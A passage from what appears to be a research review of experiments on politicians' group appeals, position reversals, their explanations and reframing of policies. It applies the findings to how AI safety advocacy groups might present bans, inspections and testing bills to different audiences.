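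People who identified as working class rated a candidate 20 to 30 points higher out of 100 when he made the appeal. Upper-middle-class respondents barely reacted, even though he said their class got too much attention. Their ratings clearly changed only for an American Republican, whom they liked more when he made the appeal, though they were not reliably more willing to vote for him.

Robison and colleagues also tested the reverse appeal, in which the candidate said he would prioritise the upper middle class. Working-class respondents lowered their ratings, and upper-middle-class respondents did not clearly raise theirs. The similar appeal favouring the working class had caused no backlash.

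In another experiment with 1,506 Danes, a Social Democrat either made the general promise to workers, proposed a tax cut on incomes below 300,000 kroner, or did both. Each version made working-class respondents about 20 points more willing to vote for him. Upper-middle-class respondents did not react to any of them.

Robison and colleagues cite *Courting the Women's Vote* (Kam, Archer and Geer 2017) and work by Holman and colleagues as exceptions to the backlash that Hersh and Schaffner found.

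### Whether outsiders think the group deserves more

In January 2021, YouGov surveyed 1,500 people in Britain about fictional Labour and Conservative candidates, some of whom promised to represent a particular group better. Candidates who promised to prioritise workers, people in small towns and rural areas, or non-graduates faced no backlash. Respondents over 35, especially those over 65, gave lower ratings to candidates who promised to prioritise young people, and younger respondents did not give those candidates higher ratings.

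YouGov surveyed another 3,200 people in June 2022. The candidates now appealed to the working class, rural residents, non-graduates, women, the elderly or ethnic minorities. On a scale from 0 to 10, members of the group being appealed to rated these candidates 1.2 points higher on average than a candidate who gave only their party, and people outside the group rated them 0.6 points higher.

Before seeing the candidates, respondents had said whether people in each group had better or worse living conditions than they deserved. These answers strongly predicted outsiders' reactions. Outsiders who thought a group had far more than it deserved rated a candidate who appealed to it 1.8 points lower, while those who thought it had far less rated the candidate 2 points higher. The pattern held after allowing for how much people liked the group. People who cared strongly about their own identity were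 less enthusiastic about appeals to others, but they generally did not punish the candidate, except for appeals to ethnic minorities.

Researchers can't randomly assign beliefs about what rural people deserve, so these answers may partly reflect other political views. But the explanation also fits the Danish and American results. In a 2012 American survey that Robison and colleagues cite, people rated the working class at 82 out of 100 on average and the rich at 50. Even upper-middle-class respondents reported a lot of sympathy for the working class, so they could agree that politicians should pay more attention to cleaners.

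### What else could explain the penalty

Ostfeld thinks white voters see attention to Latinos as a threat to their own position. White people made up 75% of Democratic voters in 1997 and 59% in 2017, according to Pew figures that The Journalist's Resource cites, so white Democrats had some reason to notice a change in which voters their party was trying to win over. But losing attention can't be enough by itself to cause a penalty, because the candidate in the class experiments openly proposed to take attention away from the upper middle class, and upper-middle-class respondents did not punish him. People may resent losing their place only to a group they think is already doing well enough or don't regard as part of their own side.

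There is little sign that outsiders care whether an appeal is symbolic or promises a policy. Neither kind changed upper-middle-class Danes' support for the candidate. In most of the class experiments, upper-middle-class respondents inferred from the symbolic appeal that the candidate was further to the left, but they did not support him less. This is some evidence against the idea that outsiders penalise a promise mainly because of what it reveals about policy. However, the promise tested was a tax cut for low earners, which is fairly mild. A promise to fund it by sharply raising taxes on everyone else might have produced a different result.

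The speaker's party does not explain much either. White Democrats penalised Obama and Clinton for Latino outreach, even though such outreach is unsurprising from a Democrat. By late 2019, every Democratic presidential candidate had endorsed a pathway to citizenship for about 800,000 young immigrants (Fortune, 2019). In the class experiments, outsiders had no consistent objection to either party's candidate. Party may matter more to the targeted group, since workers responded somewhat more strongly to right-wing candidates. Robison and colleagues suggest that an unexpected appeal may work as a costly signal, an act that an insincere speaker would avoid because it loses support.

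These results differ from those of the Williams experiments partly because the comparisons differ. Williams compared narrow promises with a popular broad one, while the class experiments and the British surveys compared candidates who made appeals with candidates who said nothing. British candidates who appealed to all groups at once also got much higher ratings than those who said nothing, so a narrow appeal may be harmless there and still be a worse choice than a broad one.

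This does not explain the conflicting findings on appeals to Latinos, because Ostfeld and Zárate et al. both compared such appeals with messages for a general audience.

For AI safety groups, the best-supported prediction is that outsiders' reactions to an appeal will depend on whether they think the people it focuses on deserve help. Most people probably think children and laid-off warehouse workers do, but they might not think so of highly paid software engineers, even if AI threatens the engineers' jobs sooner. Before choosing whom to talk about, campaigners could check this cheaply by asking people outside each group whether its members have less than they deserve.

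Almost all of this evidence is about candidates. Movements differ because they need their supporters to turn up and work together. Druckman describes an experiment by Bonilla and Tillery in which messages linking Black Lives Matter to Black feminists and LGBTQ+ people reduced willingness to take action overall. The drop was particularly marked among Black men, whom the movement already relied on.

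## Politicians and parties that reverse a position

A candidate who reverses a policy gives voters something more definite to hold against him than one who courts Latinos or workers without changing his policies. Voters may doubt what he will do in office, since a candidate who opposed a tax rise two years ago and supports one today could change his mind again after the election. They may also think worse of his character and decide that he is weak, dishonest or willing to say anything to win. Researchers have tried to distinguish these two explanations from each other and from simple disagreement with the new policy.

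The research began in 1979, when Allgeier and colleagues published a study of what they called the "waffle phenomenon." Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism*, traces the word to critics who accused President Jimmy Carter of "waffling and wiggling" on issues. Participants in the 1979 study judged strangers, not politicians, and rated those who changed their attitudes as less decisive, less reliable and worse leaders. In the 1980s other psychologists tested how people judged politicians, including a fictional president, and again found lower ratings after a reversal. But all of these experiments used college students, and only one had more than 100 participants.

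### What voters expect from a convert

Tomz and van Houweling asked people to choose between two candidates after reading each one's past and present positions on abortion and on taxes for wealthy Americans. In some pairs both candidates had changed position, in others only one had, and in others neither had. The Stanford Review's *A Guide to Flip-Flopping* covers a talk in which van Houweling presented the results. On average, a candidate who had changed won 43% of the vote against a consistent opponent's 57%. Van Houweling put the penalty for flip-flopping at 14 points, which is the gap between the two candidates. Compared with an even split, the candidate who changed lost 7 points.

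The survey also asked what people thought the candidates would do once elected. If a candidate had always wanted to raise taxes on the rich, 84% of respondents believed he would try to. If he had previously wanted to cut them, only 54% believed he would try to raise them, while 36% expected him to leave them unchanged and 8% expected him to cut them.

Doubt like this could lose him votes even among people who don't care about his character. On a scale where 0 is cutting taxes, 1 is leaving them alone and 2 is raising them, a voter at 2 whose expectations matched those percentages would have an expected distance from the convert of 0.36 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 = 0.52. Her expected distance from the candidate who had always favoured a rise would be at most 0.16 × 2 = 0.32, which assumes that everybody who doubted him expected a tax cut. She therefore has a reason to prefer the consistent candidate,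 although both now promise the same thing.

A voter who likes taxes as they are may find doubt about a candidate who has changed position reassuring. Van Houweling thought this might explain why moderates punished reversals less severely than partisans did. But moderates still punished them. A candidate who moved from a partisan position to a moderate one, as American politicians often do after winning a primary, lost support from the side he had left and also put off moderates by changing.

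### How large a majority a convert needs

A reversal brings a politician closer to some voters and takes him further from others, but the dislike of reversals can affect everyone. Suppose that each person who supports the new position raises her rating by *G* points because he now agrees with her, and each person who opposes it lowers hers by the same amount. Everyone, including people with no opinion on the issue, also takes off *d* points for the reversal itself. If a share *s* of voters supports the new position and a share *o* opposes it, the average change is

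(*s* − *o*)·*G* − *d*.

The move produces a net gain only if *s* − *o* is greater than *d*/*G*. If *G* is 20 points and *d* is 6, the new position must lead by more than 30 points. That requires more than 65% support if every voter has an opinion, or more than 55% if a fifth have none.

In *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016) describe two survey experiments about Mark Jones, a fictional state representative with ambitions for Congress. Individual voters preferred Jones if he had switched to their view than if he had kept a view they disliked. Across the public as a whole, however, he was likely to lose support by switching unless a supermajority favoured the new position. On abortion, the researchers estimated a net loss of 0.229 units on their rating scale if the public was evenly divided. The loss fell to roughly zero if 40% strongly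 supported the new position, 40% only somewhat opposed it and the rest were indifferent. A politician can therefore avoid a net loss without a supermajority if supporters of the new position care much more about the issue than its opponents do.

Tomz and van Houweling's tax question illustrates roughly how much a reversal reduces the gain from moving to a popular position. In their data, 63% of Americans favoured higher taxes on the wealthy and only 7% favoured lower ones. If two candidates both start out wanting lower taxes and one of them switches, he would be predicted to gain 43% if voters considered only how close each candidate's position was to their own. The estimated gain was 15%, according to The Stanford Review. Similarly, an AI group that dropped a call for a ban on advanced systems and backed mandatory inspections might well gain support, but it could expect to gain much less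 than a poll comparing the two policies would suggest.

In the first experiment with Jones, his change of position on abortion did him less harm among respondents who read that it happened 20 years ago than among those who read that it happened last year. This fits the idea that voters are unsure what a politician will do after a reversal, because 20 years of holding the new position is good evidence that he means it.

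The second experiment compared recent changes of position on abortion, the Social Security retirement age, nuclear power plants and sending ground troops to fight Islamic State. The penalty for changing position varied by issue. On abortion and ground troops, a Jones who had switched to the respondent's side did clearly better than one who had always disagreed with the respondent. The difference was borderline for nuclear plants and could easily have been due to chance for Social Security.

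Nobody seems to have a good rule for predicting which issues are risky for a politician or party to reverse on. Tomz and van Houweling found that voters punished reversals on taxes more than reversals on abortion, which surprised van Houweling. *Who accepts party policy change?* (Meijers and Dassonneville, 2026) cites work by Tavits that suggests the opposite. In that work, parties mostly avoided penalties for changing economic policy but faced a backlash for changes on social and cultural issues. Tavits studied how real parties' shifts affected elections, so voters were also reacting to whatever had caused the shift. In experiments on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, respondents did not penalize senators for reversing themselves if the senators ended up agreeing with them. Gooch points out that many real politicians, and the public, were turning against the Iraq war at the time.

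### Politicians who change often

Most of these experiments state the old and new positions, so researchers have to separate the effect of the reversal from the effect of the policy. *The Way She Moves* (Meijers 2023) avoided this problem by not stating the direction of the change. In December 2022, 6,957 users of a voting advice website in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, read a newspaper-style report card on a fictional candidate. Some read that the candidate had changed position more often than other representatives in recent years, particularly on childcare, climate and immigration. Others read that the candidate had changed position less often and had been especially consistent on those three issues.

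Respondents gave frequent changers an average of 4.01 out of 10 for trust, compared with 5.13 for steadfast candidates. Twenty percent would rather vote for a frequent changer than not, compared with 40% for a steadfast candidate. (The article's text gives a loss of about 2%, but the averages in its appendix show a loss of 20 points.) Perceived decisiveness fell the most, by almost 2 points out of 10, while honesty and competence fell by a point or less. Respondents seem to have thought the candidate was weak more than dishonest. They couldn't have been reacting to proximity, because they didn't know whether the candidate had moved towards their own views or away from them.

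The sample was 73% male and 63% highly educated, but weighting it to match the Flemish population barely changed the results. Meijers had expected voters to punish women more than men for changing position, but found no such difference between the candidates, Eva and Koen.

The effects probably overstate what one reversal would do, because the candidate had changed position on three issues and had changed more than other politicians. The candidate was also compared with someone unusually consistent, so part of the 20-point gap may be a reward for consistency.

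### The German experiment on reasons for a reversal

Politicians sometimes have good reasons to reverse a position. The German chancellor Angela Merkel had supported nuclear power, and her government had extended the life of the country's reactors by up to 14 years, but she called for a phase-out after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. If voters punish such a reversal as heavily as one made to get into government, politicians have little incentive to respond to new facts.

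Nasr and Hoes (2023), in *The times they are a‐changin'*, expected voters to be more forgiving of Merkel's kind of reversal. In October and November 2022, the survey firm Bilendi ran their experiment online with a representative sample of 3,127 Germans. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their predictions and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants first said how strongly they favoured vaccinating children against Covid and phasing out nuclear power. Both issues were under debate at the time, and the energy crisis caused by the war in Ukraine had reopened the argument about nuclear plants.

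Participants then read about a fictional party. Nasr and Hoes divided them at random into seven groups, or roughly 450 people each. The control group read one statement of the party's position, which was for or against the policy at random. Four groups read an old statement and a new one that contradicted it, with an introduction in which experts explained why the party had changed:

- it wanted to join a new governing coalition;
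- a new leader wanted to reform the party;
- new scientific evidence had appeared;
- a large-scale crisis had to be dealt with.

The remaining two groups read that the party had kept its position despite new evidence or despite a crisis. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to vote for the party if there were an election tomorrow, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Each participant answered for both issues and stayed in the same group.

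On Covid, each of the four reversals lowered the party's score by about half a point, or about 8% of the scale's six-point range. A party that changed its position because of new science did no better than one that did so in exchange for cabinet seats. On nuclear power the losses were similar, except that a party that changed because of a crisis did about as well as the control party. Participants may have found that reason more convincing because they were worried about their own energy bills that autumn, though the experiment didn't test this.

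Voters did not consistently prefer parties that changed position in response to new evidence or a crisis. On Covid, people were about 0.25 points more likely to vote for a party that kept its position despite new evidence or a crisis than for one that changed because of it. But if changing lowered support by about 0.5 points compared with a control party whose history participants knew nothing about, the party that kept its position was still about 0.25 points behind the control. On nuclear power, a party that ignored the crisis did worse than one that responded to it, while ignoring new science made no clear difference.

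In their published plan, Nasr and Hoes said they would compare the stubborn parties with the control group. They instead compared them with parties that changed for the same reason, which is the more useful comparison.

### Agreement and trust

Proximity was one of two factors that overturned the penalty. The party did better than the control party when it moved to the participant's own side and worse when it moved to the other side, whatever its reason for the change, including the pursuit of office.

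This is strong evidence that voters care about a party's final position, but it doesn't show that a party that switched to their side does as well as one that agreed with them all along. The control party took either side at random, so around half the control group read about a party they probably disagreed with. A party that now agrees with everyone in the comparison could do better than the control group's average and still lose some support for having changed, and Tomz and van Houweling's figures suggest that it would.

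Voters also have to notice a reversal before they can penalise it. The experiments put the old and new statements side by side, but in real life people may miss the change or forget it. The Psychonomic Society's *All previous statements are inoperative* describes research by Putnam and colleagues in which people remembered a candidate's current position accurately only if they noticed and remembered the change. A politician who quietly moves towards public opinion may avoid the penalty, but many voters will still think he holds his old view, so he also misses some of the reward.

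The penalty also depended on political trust. Participants with little trust in politics punished reversals, but the penalty shrank as trust rose and disappeared among the most trusting. On nuclear power, the most trusting participants even preferred a party that had changed its position to get into government. The role of trust is harder to interpret than that of the reasons for the change, because Nasr and Hoes could assign reasons at random but could only measure trust. Trusting people may differ in other ways, such as being happier with coalition governments, so making a distrustful person more trusting wouldn't necessarily make her more tolerant of reversals.

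Meijers and Dassonneville asked over 12,000 people in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom whether parties should be able to change their positions. Fewer than 5% said never, and in every country more people leaned towards "always" than towards "never." The strongest predictor of rejecting change was a populist outlook, the belief that a corrupt elite is working against ordinary people. When asked why parties change, people who disliked change wrote about power and self-interest, while those who accepted it wrote about new circumstances and new knowledge.

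Germans mostly accept in principle that parties may change their positions, but in the experiment they penalized parties that did. These findings don't really conflict, since someone can think parties should be free to change their minds and still be a little less inclined to vote for one that has just done so. People answering a general question also have to imagine their own example, and they may well think of a party that adopted a position they agree with.

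### When politicians explain themselves

The German experiment suggests that a politician's reasons hardly matter. However, *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning* (Robison, 2016) reports two American experiments which suggest that those reasons can matter a great deal.

In June 2014, 1,550 American adults read about an anonymous candidate's position on the Dream Act, an immigration bill. The candidate had either held the same position for two years or reversed it. In some versions, the candidate gave no explanation for the reversal. In others, the candidate said they had come to see the current system as unfair, or weighed one benefit of the bill against one drawback.

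A year later, 1,078 people read a longer profile of a member of Congress that covered the member's party, career and family. In some versions, the representative was accused of flip-flopping on a patent bill, and the fact-checkers at PolitiFact had found the accusation either false or true. When it was true, the representative either said nothing, appealed to fairness and personal conscience, or said that new information had come to light.

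Robison combined a general rating with ratings of traits such as intelligence and open-mindedness, and measured differences in standard deviations. The baseline was a consistent candidate in the immigration experiment and, in the other experiment, a representative described without mention of the patent bill.

| What respondents read | Difference in evaluation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration: reversal, no explanation | −0.30 | −0.49 to −0.11 |
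| Immigration: reversal, fairness | −0.15 | −0.34 to 0.04 |
| Immigration: reversal, benefit against cost | −0.26 | −0.44 to −0.08 |
| Patents: false accusation of reversal | −0.28 | −0.45 to −0.10 |
| Patents: reversal, no explanation | −0.40 | −0.58 to −0.22 |
| Patents: reversal, conscience | −0.15 | −0.33 to 0.03 |
| Patents: reversal, new information | −0.04 | −0.22 to 0.14 |

The patent results are more convincing than the immigration results. The representative who cited new information did 0.36 standard deviations better than the one who gave no explanation, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In the immigration results, the candidate who appealed to fairness did not do reliably worse than a consistent candidate, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that he did better than one who gave no explanation.

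In the successful explanation, the representative said only that as more details emerged, "it became clear that I needed to change course." Respondents never learned what those details were or which side the representative was now on. They could have guessed the side from the party label, but hardly anyone has strong views about patent reform, so the explanation probably didn't work by changing their minds about the policy.

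The explanation about new information also did not work by convincing readers that the representative had good motives. They rated political motives, such as winning re-election, as more important to the change than policy motives. In the immigration experiment, too, explanations did not make people think the candidate wanted to help constituents or the country, and if anything made them more suspicious of political motives. Robison suggested that people may take an explanation as a sign of respect, or that it may calm their anger, but did not test either idea.

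If explanations in the United States didn't work by making the politician's motives look better, it is less surprising that German parties mostly gained nothing from having a respectable reason. The American politicians may have benefited from giving any explanation at all. Every reversal in the German experiment came with an explanation, so Nasr and Hoes could compare one reason with another but couldn't test the effect of giving none. Perhaps a German party would have lost even more than half a point for an unexplained reversal.

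That can't be the only reason, though. A standard deviation of about 1.8 points would be fairly typical for a seven-point scale. If the German answers varied that much, a loss of half a point is about 0.28 standard deviations. The American candidate lost close to that with no explanation, so the German explanations don't seem to have helped much.

Some of the remaining difference may be due to who gave the explanation. The American participants read the politician's own words, including an admission that the critics were right. The German participants read experts' accounts of why a party had acted, which contained no admission and showed no particular respect for the voter. The American ratings also included open-mindedness, on which a politician who says he responded to new information is likely to score better, while the Germans rated how likely they were to vote for the party. An experiment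 that varied both the speaker and the reason, and included a party that said nothing, could settle the question.

Other research supports the American result in one setting. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) described to respondents a president who promised to send troops to stop an invasion and then backed down. Respondents rated him worse than a consistent president unless he said that new information had changed his mind. Voters may accept this explanation more readily from a president in a foreign crisis, where he plausibly knows things they don't, than from a party talking about vaccines.

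### Moving to an unpopular position

Voters can also judge a party's motives by whether its new position is popular, even if the party does not explain the change. Adopting an unpopular policy signals that the party means what it says, because the move can hardly be a bid for votes and risks losing them, whereas a party that adopts a popular policy may believe in it or may just want votes.

Suppose half of all parties are principled and half are opportunists. In a given year, a principled party has a 10% chance of moving to a popular position and a 10% chance of moving to an unpopular one, depending on the evidence. An opportunist has a 40% chance of making the popular move and a 5% chance of making the unpopular one. After seeing a popular move, a voter should put the chance that the party is principled at 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. After an unpopular move, she should put it at 10/(10 + 5), or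 about 67%.

*When Can Political Parties Credibly Change Their Policies?* reports two preregistered survey experiments, one with fictional parties and one with a real mainstream party that had moved towards the radical right. Participants saw shifts to unpopular positions as principled and committed, and shifts to popular ones as opportunistic. The real case was the Swedish Social Democrats' change on immigration, according to Christensen's *Shifting Motivations*, an earlier account of the research. The direction of the shift had less effect on how committed the Social Democrats seemed than on how committed the fictional parties seemed, perhaps because Swedes had decades of other evidence about the Social Democrats.

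A related British experiment, *The credibility of party policy rhetoric* (2018), showed people Labour and Conservative statements on immigration and the National Health Service. Popular statements tended to change people's views of a party's position less than unpopular ones did. So the more a party needs to change a bad reputation on an issue to win votes, the less voters believe it. *A question of commitment* found that voters judged a party's commitment differently when it moved on a core issue than when it moved on a peripheral one, whether or not they agreed with its policies. This difference mostly disappeared among people with populist attitudes, who doubted parties' motives in either case.

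These results don't necessarily contradict the German finding that motives made little difference, because the researchers measured different things. The German participants said whether they would vote for the party, while the research on costly signals mainly measured whether people believed it. A voter may become quite sure that a party sincerely supports a policy she hates, and vote against it for that reason. In the earlier formula, an unpopular move makes *s* − *o* negative, so the party loses support through proximity as well as through the dislike of reversals, even if the move makes it more credible.

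### Criticism from voters, journalists and activists

Gooch found that Americans rated a fictional candidate lower for reversing a campaign promise than for keeping it. He asked 2,694 people to rate a candidate for the House of Representatives who had campaigned on raising the annual limit on asylum seekers from 15,000 to 50,000. The group that read only about the promise rated the candidate 49.0 out of 100. The rating was 53.3 in the group that read that the candidate kept the promise after winning, and 42.8 in the group that read that the candidate now wanted to leave the limit at 15,000.

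Measured against the group that read only about the campaign, about 6 points of the 10.5-point gap between keeping and breaking the promise were a penalty for reversing, and about 4 were a reward for consistency. The common design of comparing a flip-flopper only with a consistent politician therefore tends to overstate the penalty.

Respondents noticed the new policy as well as the reversal, and they saw the candidate as more moderate and harder to predict. On a scale from 0 (very conservative) to 1 (very liberal), they placed the candidate at 0.71 after a kept promise and 0.47 after a broken one. The share who couldn't place the candidate at all was about 7 percentage points higher after a broken promise.

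Three further groups read about the reversal and were each told that one source, either voters, the media or political activists, was criticising the candidate for flip-flopping. Criticism from voters raised the candidate's rating from 42.8 to 46.4, and criticism from the media raised it by a similar amount, although Gooch had predicted that criticism would lower it further. The rise after criticism from activists was smaller and could have been due to chance. In LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop criticism from the media* (2022), Gooch suggests that people may see critics as "piling on" and feel some sympathy for the politician.

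The result deserves some caution. The *p*-values, which give the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance, were 0.032 for voters and 0.023 for the media. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of critic, and the effect contradicted the prediction. Criticism also recovered only part of the loss, since 46.4 is below the candidate's 49.0 before reversing.

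Other evidence suggests that an accusation of flip-flopping can do harm. In Robison's patent experiment, a representative whom PolitiFact had cleared still did 0.28 standard deviations worse than one whom nobody had accused. In *Does Media Coverage of Flip-Flopping Reduce Party Support in Elections?*, Nasr found that British newspapers mostly described reversals negatively, especially during campaigns. More of this coverage was associated with lower support for the party, although a party in trouble may both attract bad coverage and lose votes for other reasons.

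The difference probably lies in what the audience already knows. Gooch's respondents had just read about the reversal, so they learned nothing new about the candidate from the criticism and may have found it unkind. Respondents in the patent experiment first heard of the bill through the accusation, and some suspicion remained after fact-checkers had dismissed the accusation. Newspaper readers, too, often first learn of a reversal from a critical article. An organisation that has already announced and explained its change of policy may therefore have less to fear from critics than one that waits for them to discover it.

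Criticism from a party's own members may be a bigger problem. Lehmann's *Intra-Party Divisions and the Electoral Success of Party Policy Shifts*, a preregistered experiment with 2,400 Germans, found that voters rewarded a party for moving towards public opinion when its members were united. Preliminary results suggest that open disagreement within the party cut the reward by more than half, and that a revolt by ordinary members did as much damage as one by leading politicians. A coalition of AI groups that gives up a ban in exchange for inspections could face the same difficulty if some of its members publicly call the deal a betrayal.

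## Keeping the policy and changing the reason for it

In most flip-flop experiments, the politicians changed the policy itself, so the results don't show how listeners would react to a group that gives parents and workers different reasons for the same AI testing bill. The German experiment on Covid vaccines and nuclear power did vary the reason a party gave, but only its reason for reversing its position.

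A direct test needs a speaker who backs the same policy twice for different reasons and a listener who hears both speeches. Researchers have rarely run such a test. The closest work comes from Switzerland, where one study looked at what parties do and a later one at how voters respond.

### How Swiss parties change their arguments

Feddersen asked how a party can change its position on an issue without appearing to contradict itself. Opinion-based change, in Feddersen's terms, happens when a party changes its mind about an argument, for instance by deciding that immigration harms the economy after years of calling it a benefit. Emphasis-based change happens when a party keeps its view on every argument but talks more about some and less about others. For example, a party that thinks immigration is good for business but bad for public safety will sound more hostile to immigration if it talks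 about crime more often.

Feddersen illustrates this with an imaginary party that makes a favourable economic argument (+1) in 40% of its statements on an issue and an unfavourable moral argument (−1) in the other 60%. Its average position is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If it becomes neutral about the economics, the average falls to −0.6. It can also reach −0.6 by keeping both opinions and cutting the economic argument to 20% of its statements. An opponent could find two contradictory quotations if the party changed its economic opinion, but not if it only changed how often it made each argument.

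To see which method real parties use, Feddersen collected 8,790 press releases that the seven main Swiss parties issued between 2007 and 2016. A keyword search found 1,474 about migration. A single coder read these and noted each argument, usually about two per release, and whether the party used it to speak for migration (+1), against it (−1) or for leaving things as they were (0). Feddersen then compared each party's statements from one quarter to the next and calculated how much of the change on each argument came from emphasis and how much from opinion.

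Emphasis accounted for an average change of 0.222 points per quarter and opinion for 0.112. The gap was narrower among the moderate right-wing parties (0.222 for emphasis and 0.157 for opinion), which moved furthest towards restricting immigration. It was widest for the Swiss People's Party (SVP), Switzerland's largest party and main opponent of immigration, at 0.344 against 0.016.

The SVP's figure looks strange because the party's position barely moved in ten years, but it results from how Feddersen adds up changes. Suppose a party opposes immigration on both economic and cultural grounds, and the economic share of its statements falls from 40% to 20%. Its average position is −1 before and after. But the economic and cultural arguments have each shifted by 0.2 in opposite directions, and Feddersen adds the shifts without regard to direction, which gives 0.4 points of emphasis-based change.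 Some of what Feddersen counts as a change of position is therefore only a change of argument, which weakens the conclusion that parties prefer to *move* by changing emphasis.

It also makes the SVP the best match in the data for a group that gives several reasons for one bill. The party wanted less immigration throughout but kept varying its arguments. It still won 29.4% of the vote in 2015, so the variety can't have been ruinous. That is weak evidence about voters, though, since few of them read press releases and Feddersen did not study their reactions. Some of the variety was probably accidental. The average party issued only five or six releases on migration per quarter, so one terrorist attack or wage dispute could change the mix of arguments without anybody planning it.

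### A new argument for a new position

In *How does the communication strategy employed by political elites influence individuals' evaluation*, presented at a conference in 2025, Nadler, Feddersen and Baur showed a representative sample of the Swiss population a made-up newspaper article that quoted a fictional politician on the same issue at two points in time. Versions of the article varied whether the politician changed position and, independently, whether the politician switched to a new argument. The researchers measured how credible participants found the politician and whether they would vote for that politician.

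Nadler and colleagues found that voters were more forgiving of a politician who changed position if the argument changed too. This supports Feddersen's idea that a new argument helps a party to save face. The study also included a politician who kept the position and changed only the argument, as the AI group does, but the conference abstract gives no ratings for that politician, no effect sizes and no sample size.

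We can't predict the missing result from the reported one, because a new argument may help for either of two reasons. It may explain the change in position. A politician who praised immigration for its effect on growth, and now wants limits because of rising rents, has given voters some idea of why the position changed. If that is why it helps, a new argument from a politician who hasn't changed position might just seem odd, because there is no change to explain. Alternatively, a new argument may make the contradiction harder to notice, since growth and rents sound like separate subjects. In that case, changing only the argument should do little harm, because there is no contradiction to notice.

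### One policy with two justifications

In other experiments, the policy stays the same and each person sees only one reason for it. The results explain why campaigners are tempted to vary their reasons.

Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, asked people in six European countries to evaluate identical climate-related policies. The introduction said either that the policies would limit climate change or that they would make energy supplies more secure. The two reasons produced about the same support on average, but people who considered climate the most important crisis were more supportive when they read the climate reason, while people who put the economy or immigration first were more supportive when they read the energy reason. A campaign that gave everyone the same reason would therefore gain little by switching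 to the other, but it would do better with both groups if it could show each person only the reason that suited them.

A moral argument written for one side does not always put off the other. In *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023) found that a candidate who wanted to reduce inequality won more support when he defended his policies with "binding" values, such as loyalty and respect for tradition, which usually appeal more to conservatives. Support rose by 10 points out of 100 among conservatives and by 4 in the whole sample. If a third of participants were conservative, support among everyone else rose by about 1 point on average, so the candidate could have used the same argument with everybody.

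Tailoring may also be less necessary than it seems. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (2025) criticises earlier experiments on moral reframing, the practice of defending a policy with the other side's values. It considers one prominent study inconclusive about whether conservatives also respond to arguments about harm and fairness, because the study was not designed to test this. If they do, a campaign could sometimes use the same moral argument for both sides.

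Bütler and Maréchal (2007), in *Framing Effects in Political Decision Making*, studied a Swiss ballot with two virtually identical initiatives to lower the retirement age. The parties, the government and interest groups made matching recommendations on both, yet approval differed by nearly seven percentage points. If everyone voted on both, at least that share of voters must have accepted one and rejected the other. So the presentation of a policy can matter even when people can compare two versions side by side. But these voters were not judging a speaker who had given them two different reasons, so Bütler and Maréchal could not tell whether the comparison made anyone lose trust.

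American senators adapt their explanations to individual voters. Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015), in *Explaining Explanations*, sent all 100 senators two letters from constituents, one in favour of immigration reform and one against it. A Senate vote had recently, in effect, killed a reform bill. Senators were as likely to tell opponents as supporters how they had voted, but they added different information for each. A senator who had voted for the reform would admit this to an opponent, then often mention supporting more money for border security.

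In a second experiment, ordinary people read examples of the senators' real replies. They were more likely to support a senator who had tailored the reply to their views than one who just explained the vote. They also often misreported how the senator had voted, even though they had read it in the reply. Some of the senators' gains may therefore have come from a misunderstanding, and a reader who later discovered the actual vote could feel cheated. The senators mostly pointed to other positions they held instead of giving a new reason for the same vote, so their replies were similar to reframing but not the same.

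None of these experiments told people that the speaker had given someone else a different reason. A parent in such an experiment would read the child safety leaflet and never hear about the speech on extinction. The experiments show what a campaign can gain from choosing its reasons carefully, but they don't measure any support it would lose if people learned about the other reason, which is the risk the AI group should worry about most.

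### When people doubt the stated reason

The closest evidence on that penalty concerns leaders whose private motives may differ from what they say in public. Van Zant and Moore (2015), in *Leaders' Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, compared moral reasons with practical ones. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support*, 252 people read about a chief executive who wanted to give employees free healthy meals. Some read that the meals would improve employees' wellbeing, and others that they would get employees to work longer hours and take fewer sick days. Those who read the moral reason supported the plan more and thought the executive was a better person.

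Public policies showed the same pattern. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's the right thing to do* gives the example of a retirement planning agency. One version of the text justified the agency by the comfort and dignity of retired people, and another by the savings in public funds.

Van Zant and Moore then examined cases where a leader's public reasons differed from their private motives. People's support for the policy depended more on what they believed about the leader's private motives than on the leader's public stance. In another experiment, 251 people read that the executive was either kind and caring or cruel and neglectful. They were willing to support the kind executive's meal plan whether the stated reason was moral or practical.

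If this carries over to campaigns, a parent who decides that a child safety group is really worried about extinction will judge its bill largely by what she thinks of that worry, which she may find far-fetched. But Van Zant and Moore contrasted moral motives with practical ones such as productivity, and wanting to prevent human extinction is hardly selfish. The group might therefore lose less from exposure than a company whose concern for its workers turned out to be about reducing sick days. It would probably lose more if she thought it had deliberately hidden the motive from her.

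People who might use moral reframing worry about sincerity too. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) asked 249 American liberals whether they would use the technique. Those who were willing thought it would work, while those who objected were concerned about integrity.

### Moral reasons make later changes harder

The reason a group chooses for a policy can also affect what happens if it later changes that policy. In 2017, Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt published 15 experiments, with nearly 6,000 participants, on leaders who gave up a position they had defended on moral grounds. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one in which almost 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The politician justified the position either as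 a matter of justice or on practical grounds, such as avoiding the cost of changing government systems. Participants rated the politician, read that he or she had switched sides, and then rated the politician again.

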